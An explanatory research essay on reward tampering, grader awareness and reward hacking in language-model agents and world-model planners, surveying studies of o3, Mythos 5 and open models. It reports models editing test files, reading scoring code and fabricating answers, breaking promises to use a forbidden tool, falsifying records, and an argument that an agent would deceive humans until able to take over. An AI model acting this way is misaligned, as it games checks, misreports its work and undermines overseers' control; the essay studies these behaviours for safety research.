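Trained models can be wrong about who is grading them or what the grader rewards. As reinforcement learning continued, o3 considered an increasingly wide range of possibilities about what its environment rewarded, which suggests that it wasn't settling on the correct one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also describe cases in which a model recognises that it is in an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience. They quote the evaluation group METR's finding that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation. The wrong name may be partly a matter of vocabulary, because some OpenAI models use "Redwood", the name of an AI safety group, for almost anything to do with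 safety or testing.

In every confirmed case of metagaming in the samples of real use, the model reasoned about oversight but showed no awareness that it was in deployment.

Mythos 5 seems to have been wrong about other facts of its own situation too. In one case, the user asked for an exhaustive survey, but the model gave up after a single search. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model associated that moment with running out of tokens (words or parts of words), although a counter in its prompt showed 2.43 million left.

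The fall in reward under steering is the best evidence that a model's idea of its grader can be accurate. But this evidence concerns style, in environments like those the model trained in. It doesn't show that the model could identify the file or machine that computes its reward, which an agent would need to do to tamper with it.

### From a model that acts to a model that simulates

In all these experiments, the language model is the agent, and the grader scores what it writes and does. A planner can instead use the same model as a world model that predicts what a terminal would print after another agent's action. The reward process that scored the language model during its own training is then separate from the one that scores the agent planning with it. Any grader awareness that the model picked up in reinforcement learning is about its own training.

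The general knowledge should still be useful because the weights are the same. If a model can infer that its own code may face hidden tests, it can probably also predict that hidden tests will run after another agent submits code. In the calendar example, it might predict that the edited script will print 1 but the final reward will still be 0.

The link between a grader and the agent may not carry over to a simulator, which might even represent the wrong grader. For example, the Qwen team's simulator learned to exploit the judge that scored its predictions. If the simulator represented that judge, the representation would affect an agent's rollouts but give the agent no information about its own reward process.

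The two reward processes are the same when one model both acts and predicts, as in one of the Qwen team's experiments. Some metagaming is a short rollout of this kind. When o3 reasoned about a way around a requirement and then about whether hidden tests would detect it, it was imagining an action and predicting its own grader's response. The studies of o3 and Mythos 5 are therefore most relevant to agents that plan in their own written reasoning, and much less relevant to agents that consult a separate simulator.

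A simulator may not use even the general knowledge unprompted. Mythos 5 showed much more grader awareness in certain training environments than in real use. A request to predict a command's output doesn't much resemble either setting, so rates from either are a poor guide to how often a simulator would consider graders.

Anthropic's steering method could help answer this. An experimenter would have a language model simulate the calendar container and predict the agent's reward for editing the script, then repeat the prediction with the grader representation suppressed. If the predicted reward changed but predictions about ordinary files did not, the representation would be affecting the rollouts. Adding the two-script test would show whether the model applies that representation to the right script.

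## How a tampering plan gets into a search

A world model may correctly predict what an edited scoring script would print, but that prediction affects the agent's choice only if at least one rollout includes the edit. This depends largely on how the planner generates rollouts.

### Random sampling

The simplest planner, called random shooting, draws action sequences at random, simulates each one and picks the best. *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019) notes that a random sequence often doesn't lead to meaningful behaviour, and that the method works poorly with long plans and large numbers of possible actions.

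Random search can find a tampering plan if the plan is short and the agent has few actions to choose from. In the grid world where stepping on a tile flips the agent's reward, suppose the agent has four moves and only one five-move path leads to the tile. A random sequence follows that path once in 1,024 times, so a planner that tries 1,000 sequences has a 62 per cent chance of including it, without any knowledge of how rewards work. But at a terminal, a given 20-character command turns up about once in $4 \times 10^{39}$ random strings of that length. A planner that typed at random would almost certainly fail both to edit the scoring script and to repair the calendar.

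Most planners therefore narrow the search. The *cross-entropy method* draws a batch of sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best few, fits the distribution to those and draws again. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, the new centre of the distribution is the average of the sequences it kept:

$$\mu^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} V^{(j)}$$

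$K$ is the number of sequences kept, and $V^{(j)}$ is the $j$th kept sequence, written as a list of numbers such as the movements of a robot arm. The kept sequences also determine the new spread. In one of its planning tests, *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) drew 300 sequences per round, kept 10 and ran 15 rounds, or 4,500 rollouts in all.

A planner can also start from what the agent has already learned to do. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) samples actions close to those that trained policies would take, because uniform sampling scales badly to long plans. Such a search explores small variations on learned behavior, so if a robot has never reached for the camera used to score it, few rollouts will include that action.

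### Tree search guided by a learned prior

Tree search builds branching sequences of actions, one action at a time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that guides this search with a neural network. For each position, the network estimates the outcome of the game and gives every move a probability, called its *prior*. In chess, AlphaZero convincingly beat the champion program Stockfish, although it searched only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The network made up for the difference by concentrating the search on the most promising moves.

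MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, runs the same kind of search inside a learned world model. In each state $s$, the search follows the action $a$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

This is the PUCT rule. Its terms are:

- $Q(s,a)$, the average value of the simulations that have taken action $a$ from this state.
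- $P(s,a)$, the prior probability of the action.
- $N(s,a)$, the number of times the search has already tried the action. The sum over $b$ counts the tries of all actions from this state.
- $c$, the weight of the second part of the formula. In MuZero it starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of tries.

Each simulation follows the rule down the tree until it reaches a new state, adds that state to the tree, and passes the state's estimated value back to every action on the path. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the prior steers the search towards promising actions and the count steers it towards unexplored ones.

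Suppose the calendar agent's search has only two options, starting the repair and editing the script, and they have the earlier invented scores of 0.58 and 0.97. An untried action starts with $Q=0$. If the prior for the edit is 0.2 per cent, MuZero's constants imply that the search first tries it after about 22,000 simulations. With a prior of 5 per cent, it tries the edit after about 120. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. (This calculation leaves out MuZero's rescaling of values and the noise that AlphaZero adds to the prior to encourage exploration.)

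A low prior therefore has a different effect here than in random sampling. If 800 independent rollouts each had a 0.2 per cent chance of tampering, about 80 per cent of searches would include at least one that tampered. A tree search of the same size with a prior of 0.2 per cent would include none, because the prior determines how many simulations run before the search first tries an action. If the search tries the edit early, the edit soon gets most of the simulations. In the 5 per cent case, it would get about 680 of the 800, and MuZero chooses its real action in proportion to these counts.

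### Proposals from a language model

A text-based agent can use a language model to suggest which actions to simulate. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, describes several systems that plan this way.

WebDreamer, from *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is an example. A language model proposed actions on a web page and then removed the ones not worth simulating. The world model described the effect of each remaining action, and GPT-4o scored the results as complete, on track or incorrect. Success rates fell without the removal step.

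Looking one step ahead worked best. With two or three steps, the model proposed follow-up actions that seemed relevant but weren't available on the page it had just predicted. Rollouts from different first actions also became harder to tell apart, because they all looked roughly right.

Tampering is much easier to propose with this method than with random typing. People have written a lot about opening and editing test scripts, so a language model can suggest a working command in a single step. But the task description makes such suggestions less likely, because a model asked to fix leap years will mostly suggest changes to the calendar code.

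If the same language model both proposes plans and simulates their outcomes, pretraining can make it both more likely to propose tampering and more accurate at predicting the results. In a system with separate components, the proposer may never give a well-informed world model a tampering plan to simulate.

### Policies trained in imagination

Agents such as Dreamer 4 learn from imagined rollouts before they act. The current policy chooses the actions in these rollouts, so they reflect what it already tends to do. If the policy tampers in one rollout in a million and each update uses 1,000 rollouts, training will take about 1,000 updates, on average, to produce one example of tampering. If it tampers in 0.2 per cent of rollouts, each update will include about two examples.

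Once tampering rollouts appear and score well, training makes them more common, at a rate that is hard to predict from their initial frequency. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that when language models learned to code by reinforcement learning, the initial rate of reward hacking did not by itself determine when hacking became dominant. The timing varied a lot between training recipes and even between repeated runs of the same recipe. Their training runs used real rewards, but a policy trained in imagination has the same feedback loop.

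MuZero has a similar loop because it trains the prior to match the search's choices. If one search favours a tampering plan, that plan gets a higher prior in later searches.

### Where knowledge of the grader enters

A search may almost never sample a rollout, even if the agent could take the actions in it and the world model could simulate them. For example, MuZero can consider illegal moves inside its search tree, but it rarely does because its network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. A prior trained on records in which no agent ever edits a scoring script would likewise leave out such edits, even if the world model could simulate them perfectly.

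Even before any simulation takes place, knowledge of the reward process can therefore make the planner more likely to propose the edit. It also affects the world model's prediction of what the edit does.

Knowledge also helps the planner join steps into a coherent plan. Suppose tampering takes two actions, opening the script and changing it, and the planner has a 0.1 per cent chance of proposing each at the right moment. The chance of proposing the whole plan is then one in a million. If knowledge of scoring scripts raises the chance for each action to 4.5 per cent, the chance for the whole plan rises to about 0.2 per cent. A four-action plan would get the same overall increase if the chance for each action rose from about 3 to 21 per cent, so longer plans need a smaller proportional gain at each step.

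The world model also has to keep its predictions consistent from one step to the next. Li and colleagues report that errors compound over successive predictions, so accurate single steps don't guarantee a reliable long rollout. A model might correctly predict that the agent can remove a script's write protection, then predict two steps later that the edit fails, as if the protection were still in place.

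### The chance that a search includes tampering

If each rollout tampers with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ rollouts does so is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With 1,000 rollouts, this is about 0.1 per cent if $p$ is one in a million, and about 86 per cent if $p$ is 0.2 per cent. These values of $p$ are purely illustrative, as are the other numbers in this table:

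| Search | Chance of at least one tampering rollout |
|---|---|
| $p$ is one in a million, 1,000 rollouts | 0.1% |
| $p$ is 0.2%, 1,000 rollouts | 86% |
| $p$ is 0.2%, but only 20 rollouts | 4% |
| $p$ is 0.2%, 1,000 rollouts, but pruning removes 99% of tampering proposals | 2% |
| $p$ is 2% on one task in ten and 0 on the rest, 1,000 rollouts | 10% |

A small search budget makes a tampering plan much less likely to enter the search, and agents that use language models often have small budgets because each simulated step takes a lot of compute. A planner like WebDreamer compares only a few actions at a time.

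Pruning can narrow the set of candidate actions further. A filter like WebDreamer's might remove the edit because it is unrelated to leap years. But a filter that selects actions likely to lead to a passing score might keep the edit and remove some of the repairs.

In the last row, the average $p$ is still 0.2 per cent, but the rollouts in each search are correlated. They start from the same state and use the same model, so if one is likely to tamper, the others are too. On nine tasks out of ten, extra rollouts don't help find a tampering plan. When $p$ varies between tasks like this, the chance of finding one is always lower than the formula gives for the average $p$.

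The cross-entropy method adds another source of correlation. A version that chooses between whole text plans might run 300 rollouts per round and keep the best 10. If $p$ starts at 0.2 per cent, the first round has a 45 per cent chance of containing a tampering plan. If it contains one, and that plan scores among the best ten, the next round will propose tampering about 10 per cent of the time. Those 30 or so rollouts may then fill all ten places, after which every proposed plan involves tampering. If the first round contains none, the fitted probability falls to zero and tampering never appears. The formula for independent rollouts would put the chance of tampering appearing in 4,500 rollouts at more than 99.9 per cent, but the actual chance is about 45 per cent. In practice, engineers often smooth the updates and keep a minimum spread, which gives rare plans more chances to appear.

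Low probabilities also add up over many tasks. If an agent runs 10 searches of 1,000 rollouts for each of 10,000 tasks, about 100 of its 100 million rollouts would tamper even if $p$ is one in a million. Tampering would therefore appear in some searches without any knowledge of graders, but that knowledge could make it appear in most searches instead of one in a thousand.

### What a better-informed model also predicts

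A world model's knowledge of a grader includes the grader's defences. The model might predict that the container will block a tampering edit, that a reviewer will notice it, or that the container will reset and delete the agent's work. In a tree search, predicting that the edit will be blocked gives it a low value, so the PUCT rule allocates few further simulations to it. The search then contains a short tampering rollout that it soon abandons.

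In the calendar example, suppose the model predicts a 20 per cent chance that a reviewer catches the edit and cancels the reward. The edit's score falls from 0.97 to about 0.78, still above the repair's 0.58. If being caught also reduces the agent's reward on later tasks by more than about one point, the repair scores higher, provided the planning horizon includes those tasks.

A very capable agent that predicts it would be caught might only postpone tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent which expects humans to shut it down for tampering would wait until it had a workable plan for taking over, and would have reason to deceive them until then. This is a theoretical argument about agents that are far more capable than the calendar agent and plan much further ahead.

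Current models may also be better at predicting the benefits of tampering than its costs. *World of Workflows* (2026) tested leading language models in simulated business software with more than 4,000 hidden rules, where one change can set off others in connected databases. The models consistently failed to predict these side effects. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) gave models the relevant rules. In the two cases it examined in detail, the models predicted 75 to 85 per cent of the changes caused by the first two rules, but only 4 to 11 per cent of those caused by rules much further down the chain.

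The edit immediately makes the script print 1, but detection comes later, when a nightly job compares the script with a stored copy and reports the difference. A model that captures only part of this process could therefore predict the reward but not the detection. Tampering would then look better than it would if the model predicted both or neither.

The evidence for this is thin because neither study involved graders. People also write a lot about cheats getting caught, so detection may be easier to predict than an obscure database update. O3's reasoning about workarounds often included whether hidden tests would catch them.

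### Plans that work only in imagination

A tampering plan can also score well through model exploitation, where the plan benefits from an error in the world model. For example, the model may predict that editing the grader will raise the reward, when the real grader runs from a clean copy that the edit doesn't touch. *RENEW* (2026) calls model exploitation the central vulnerability of agents that plan with a learned model.

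*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a trained planner that had to move a cube with a robot arm. One of the world models predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm even when the gripper missed it, and no improvement in search could fix that error. The remedy was to run the planner for real, collect its failures, and retrain both the world model and the planner. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83 to 89 per cent with this world model, and from 67 to 85 per cent with another.

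Applying this remedy to graders would be awkward. The agent would have to carry out its imagined tampering plans for the world model to learn which ones fail, and the model would also learn about any that succeed.

Language simulators have similar weaknesses. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents against a language model that played a user. When the simulated user's replies varied little, the agent earned higher rewards, but its real competence got worse. It seemed to have learned phrasings that drew favourable replies from that model. This is not reward tampering, because the agent did not interfere with anything, and it did not need to know how rewards work.

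A high predicted score for tampering is therefore weak evidence that the world model has learned how the grader works. To find out whether a tampering plan really works, an experimenter has to carry it out in a copy of the real setup. Li and colleagues describe a general measure called the consistency ratio, which is the share of plans successful in the world model that also succeed in the real environment. It stays high in structured environments but drops in open-ended ones. An experimenter could calculate it separately for tampering plans.

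### Imperfect world models are exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from May, asks when a planner can avoid model exploitation altogether. It defines exploitation by how two models rank policies. Let $T$ be the real environment, $T'$ the world model, and $J_T(\pi)$ the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ gets on average in $T$. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

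$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

In other words, the world model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. In the calendar example, suppose $\pi$ repairs the program, $\pi'$ edits the script, and the real grader is a clean copy. That grader gives the repair 0.58 and the edit 0. If the world model gives the edit 0.97, the pair is exploitable.

The main theorem is that exploitation is nearly unavoidable when the agent can choose from a rich enough set of policies. The set is rich enough if it contains an *open* subset, meaning some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. Any two models are then exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

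The proof considers small changes to a policy. If every small change that improves the policy in the world model also improves it in reality, the model and reality must rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, some small change improves the policy in one and makes it worse in the other, and the policies before and after that change form an exploiting pair. Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't rule out such pairs, because the result holds for the set of all policies within a small margin of the best. It also holds for policies that are almost, but not completely, deterministic.

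The theorem applies most directly to agents that train a policy in imagination, because training adjusts probabilities continuously. A planner that compares three fixed plans instead chooses from a finite set. No known simple condition rules out exploitation in finite sets, but a particular set may happen to be safe. For example, the calendar agent's model could be wrong about many things and still rank the three plans correctly.

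Many of these reversals could be tiny. The paper therefore also defines a weaker condition, in which each model must prefer its own favourite by more than a margin $\varepsilon$. Reversals of that size are impossible if the agent doesn't look too far ahead. The *safe horizon* is

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The guarantee holds if the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most $H$. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter to the agent. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The model's error, $\delta$, is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the predicted and real probabilities of what happens next. It is 0 for a perfect model and 1 for a model that is completely wrong about at least one action.

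In the calendar example, $\gamma$ is 0.98, so the effective horizon is 50 steps. To rule out reversals larger than 0.3, the model's error must be below about 0.00012 for every action in every state. If the error is 0.01, the safe horizon is about 6 steps.

No better general formula is possible, because some pairs of models reach the limit exactly. For most pairs, though, the limit is higher than the largest actual reversal. In two exploitable examples with an effective horizon of 10, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula gave limits of 8.79 and 8.52. The results also assume finitely many states and an agent that observes the full state, which an agent in a container rarely does.

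### A model that half knows its grader

The theorem treats the reward as a fixed function of states and actions. Applying it to tampering requires including the grader in the state, so that a false belief about the script becomes an error in predicting what happens next.

Because $\delta$ is the worst error rather than the average, one such prediction can remove the guarantee. Suppose the model's only error is to predict a 99 per cent chance that the edit will change the official score, when the real chance is zero. Then $\delta$ is 0.99, and the safe horizon for a margin of 0.3 is about 1.3 steps. A model with general knowledge of scoring scripts but none of this one could easily make this mistake, because in most projects editing the script does change how it behaves.

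The standard way to limit such errors is to plan over a shorter horizon, but this could make tampering more attractive. A horizon of 1.3 steps corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.23. The ten-action repair then scores about one in a million, while the two-action edit still scores 0.23. The guarantee limits how far the model's ranking can differ from reality, but with so short a horizon even a perfect model would rank the edit first if the edit worked.

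The definition also covers errors in the other direction. If editing the script really would bring a reward of 1, but the model wrongly predicts that the container will block the edit, the model again ranks the wrong plan higher, and the agent repairs the calendar because of that mistake. Correcting the model would remove the exploitation and lead the agent to tamper. The theorem assumes that the reward measures what designers want, so it can't count this mistake as useful.

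Pretraining might also weaken one practical defence against model exploitation. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues trained several small models alongside the world model to predict what comes next. Where the small models disagree, the world model is probably outside the region it has learned, so training discards rollouts with too many steps there. In a driving simulator, this filter and an exploration bonus together raised the average reward from 375 to 476.

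In an agent that has learned only from its own experience, the filter would probably discard most tampering rollouts, because the small models have no data about edited scripts and would disagree. Models that had all learned from the same internet text would probably agree that an edited script prints 1, and the rollout would pass the filter even if the real grader were on another machine. The exploration bonus, by contrast, rewards the agent for reaching states where the models disagree, so it could draw an agent that has learned only from its own experience towards its grader.

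## What happens when knowledge of the grader is added, revealed or withheld

If knowledge of its grader makes an agent more likely to tamper, then agents should tamper more when given that knowledge and less when it is withheld. Researchers have come close to testing this with language models that act directly, by letting them see scoring code, training them on documents about graders, and removing text from their training data. Most of these experiments measure reward hacking of all kinds, not just tampering.

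### Letting the model see the scoring code

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* compared how often an early version of o3 reward hacked on two sets of tasks. It hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent, and o3 hacked in every run of one RE-Bench task.

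On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have primed the model to consider doing so. In a planning agent, learning how the scoring works would improve the world model's predictions, while priming would separately make the planner more likely to propose tampering.

However, the two sets differ in other ways. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and that they use different scaffolding, the software that lets a language model act as an agent. METR also searched for hacks differently. On RE-Bench, people inspected unusually high scores and then read every run in the groups of tasks where they had found hacking. On HCAST, where no run can score above 1, a language model picked out suspicious runs for people to check. When METR tried both methods on an older model's runs, the two together found five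 hacks. The language model missed one of these, and the check of high scores missed two. Errors of that size could not produce a 43-fold difference, but they make the exact figure unreliable.

A model can also try to cheat without seeing anything to exploit. On one task, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored in its environment and wrote code to read them, but there were none. This looks like generic knowledge, or a habit from training, misapplied.

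No later study appears to have varied only whether the agent can see its scoring code. The closest is *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), which planted opportunities to cheat in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution or visible source code with a bug. Because the opportunities were planted, software could automatically record when a model used one. When three of the games were made harder but kept the same opportunities, most of the five models cheated more, so difficulty could explain part of METR's result. On the same game, models cheated less when the opportunity was harder to find, so access to the relevant information seems to matter too.

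In another experiment, Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models that cheated often started only after several games, but then nearly always cheated again. Finding the file once may have given them the knowledge they lacked, or some runs may have been more inclined to cheat from the start.

Visible scoring code affects some models much more than others. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of reward hacking by 32 to 170 per cent, with the tasks and information unchanged. In one task, the agent had to summarise a missing article and could read the scoring file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the file, found that it checked only the format of the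 answer, and made up a summary.

A cleaner test could use the calendar container from the earlier example. The agent could overwrite the scoring script in every version. In one version it could also read the script, in another it could read only a similar script that scores a different project, and in a third it could read neither. If the other project's script increased tampering as much as the real one, priming would be the better explanation. If only the real script increased tampering, the agent would be using specific knowledge of its own grader.

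### Adding knowledge before reinforcement learning

Researchers can also put knowledge of the grader into a model's weights. In *synthetic document finetuning*, one language model writes thousands of invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that treat a claim as true. Researchers then train another model to predict each next word of these documents, as in pretraining. Afterwards, that model tends to act as if it believed the claim, even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

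In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model on documents describing several ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem, then gave it reinforcement learning in coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to hack and also began to behave badly in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research. In another version, the prompt described the hacks instead. Since both versions supplied the knowledge, comparing them does not show whether the model would have learned to hack without it.

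Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment in March 2026 with four open models and about 70,000 documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models trained on the documents mentioned one of the specific hacks 25 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for the original models, so the documents had conveyed the information. But before reinforcement learning, and without hints in the prompt, the trained models hacked very rarely and the original models never did.

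That small difference could still matter a great deal, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already tries. The two Olmo models hacked reliably after reinforcement learning, but only once Golechha and colleagues had adjusted the training to encourage exploration. The two GPT-OSS models did not learn to hack from the documents alone, but they did when the prompt also described the hacks. Knowledge in the weights was therefore enough for some models, while others seem to have needed a reminder in the prompt.

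Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four small open models on roughly 47,000 documents about the testing environment, then on ordinary conversations, and finally with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. The grader that gave the reward had known weaknesses. A stricter grader checked the same programs but was not used in training. The team counted a program as a confirmed hack if it contained one of three known methods, passed the weak grader and failed the strict one.

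All four models learned to hack, although the prompt did not mention hacking and the documents described it as misaligned behaviour. The models learned the methods but either did not adopt the negative view of hacking or did not act on it.

Hu and colleagues then studied whether hacks spread from one agent to another. They gave other models up to ten programs by a hacking agent that had passed the weak grader on different tasks, and counted how often those models submitted hacks of their own. As controls, they used agents that had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning:

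| Training of the agent whose programs the others read | Did it pass the weak grader? | Highest hacking rate among 14 models that read its programs |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | Rarely | 0% |
| Documents only | Rarely | 2% |
| Documents, then reinforcement learning | Increasingly often during training | 85% |

This is the best evidence so far that adding knowledge can cause reward hacking. Models given the same reinforcement learning but not the documents seldom found a way past the grader, and the documents had little effect without reinforcement learning. But the last column measures how hacks spread, not how often the control agents hacked. The models were also small, and a larger one may already have enough knowledge from pretraining. Højmark and colleagues describe versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that the AI safety group Redwood Research trained by reinforcement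 learning on coding tasks. Both learned to edit the files containing their tests.

Training on documents can also speed up hacking that would have happened anyway. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. During reinforcement learning, this model learned to hack sooner and more reliably than the original model. In runs where the original model learned to hack, it also ended up hacking nearly all the time. The prompt described the hacks to both models, so the documents may have contributed more by approving of hacking than by adding knowledge about it.

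### Changing what the model believes its grader rewards

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how much documents describing what a grader rewards changed a model's behaviour. The documents did not explain how to cheat.

Telling a model in its prompt what the grader rewards does not work well, because the model may not believe it, or may conclude that it is being tested and act accordingly. Putting the information in documents avoids some of this, but in early attempts, a model that learned that one authority preferred a certain coding style often inferred that others did too. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a style and concluded that the leadership must want to comply. A model that adopts a style after learning that the grader likes it might therefore be trying to please its users, having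 inferred that they like it too.

The team solved this by inventing two worlds in which the authorities conflict. In one, the grader prefers a certain feature and another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They trained a separate copy of the model on documents from each world and gave both copies the same tasks. A model that follows the grader will show the feature more often in the world where the grader prefers it, while one that follows the developer will show it less often there.

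Let $p_1$ be how often the feature appears in the world where the grader prefers it, and $p_2$ how often it appears in the world where the developer does. The measure is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} p_1 - \operatorname{logit} p_2, \qquad \text{where } \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm of the odds is useful because a simple difference in percentages has little room to grow when a feature is already very common or very rare. (The team also smoothed the rates slightly, since a rate of exactly 0 or 100 per cent would make the result infinite.)

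The features were three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The authorities were an OpenAI grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. For each authority and preference, the team generated about 4,600 documents. The team left out any example of an AI model following the preference, because the model trained on the documents might have copied the behaviour without caring about the grader.

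To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or the leadership. In short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. In three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way and the extra training was too weak to reverse it.

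They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while results for conflicts between two other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in some tests and uncertain in others, and it comes from a single training run. The method also gave higher scores to the two Redwood models that had learned to edit their tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned.

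### Why the same belief had different effects

The most striking result concerns honesty. In one task, a supervisor makes the agent promise not to use a file-editing tool, but the agent cannot finish the work without it. Højmark and colleagues trained copies of an early and a late o3 checkpoint to believe either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. They then counted broken promises. The last column applies the formula above to the rounded percentages:

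| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds that the agent would break a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a test where the agent could falsify records.

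A simple model shows how similar beliefs could have such different effects. Suppose the log-odds that the agent breaks its promise are

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{break}) = b + w\,\big(\hat{r}_{\text{break}} - \hat{r}_{\text{keep}}\big)$$

Here $\hat{r}_{\text{break}}$ and $\hat{r}_{\text{keep}}$ are the rewards the agent expects for each choice, $w$ is how much expected reward influences its choice, and $b$ covers everything else. The documents change the expected rewards. If both checkpoints absorbed the documents equally well, $w$ must have been between five and six times as large at the late checkpoint. This would mean that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to its beliefs about the grader.

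The late checkpoint might instead have learned the documents better, or recalled them more often because it reasoned for longer. Højmark and colleagues found that these explanations could not adequately explain the growing preference for the grader in the coding tests.

Compared with the original late checkpoint, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task barely changed how often the model broke promises. Nearly all the change came from the opposite belief, which made the model more honest. So the late checkpoint seems to have already been acting as if its grader rewarded finished tasks, presumably because of its training. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises, perhaps because both made the model think about honesty.

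In one published example, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's demand for honesty, then reasoned that a grader would run unit tests and mark the task as failed if the model kept its promise. It made the promise and broke it. The example shows the model treating a grader it had read about in training as the one scoring it now, which is the link that self-locating knowledge requires. The team chose this example for its clarity, so it does not show how common such reasoning is.

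The results support the claim that beliefs about reward can change what a model does. They do not show whether beliefs about the machinery that produces the reward would lead a model to plan to tamper with it. Breaking a promise in order to use a forbidden tool does not interfere with the grader, and the documents contained nothing about how to change a grader's verdict.

### Withholding knowledge

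Developers could instead keep information about graders out of pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this for a different subject in *Deep Ignorance*. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites their work as evidence that rigorous filtering can leave a model ignorant of a chosen technical topic.

*Alignment Pretraining* found that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved alignment more than only removing discussion of misaligned ones. Many of the added documents described an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A model that had learned about misbehaviour together with reasons to avoid it therefore did better than one that had read little about misbehaviour. The comparison measured general alignment, not reward tampering, so it can't show whether filtering would make a model propose fewer edits to a scoring script.

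The benefit of added documents may not last either. Jose and Stastny cite work at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues (2026), who found that the effects of training on documents about aligned AI often disappeared after further training and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

### Could the model work it out from the code?

Filtering training data is likely to be much less effective when the agent can find the missing information in its environment. An agent that understands ordinary code can read the calendar container's scoring script and predict what an edited version would print, even if its training data never mentioned reward tampering. To prevent this, developers would have to remove the general programming knowledge that makes the agent useful.

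In experiments by Hu and colleagues, some models readily copied test hacking from examples. After reading ten programs by an agent that hacked its tests, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85 per cent of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 17 per cent and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 per cent. GPT-5.5 hacked more often when it could revise its work after seeing error messages, doing so in about 25 per cent of the cases where its first attempt had failed. These models had not gone through filtered pretraining, so the examples may have prompted them to use methods they already knew. A filtered model would have to learn the method from the examples, and most of the open models in the study seldom copied it.

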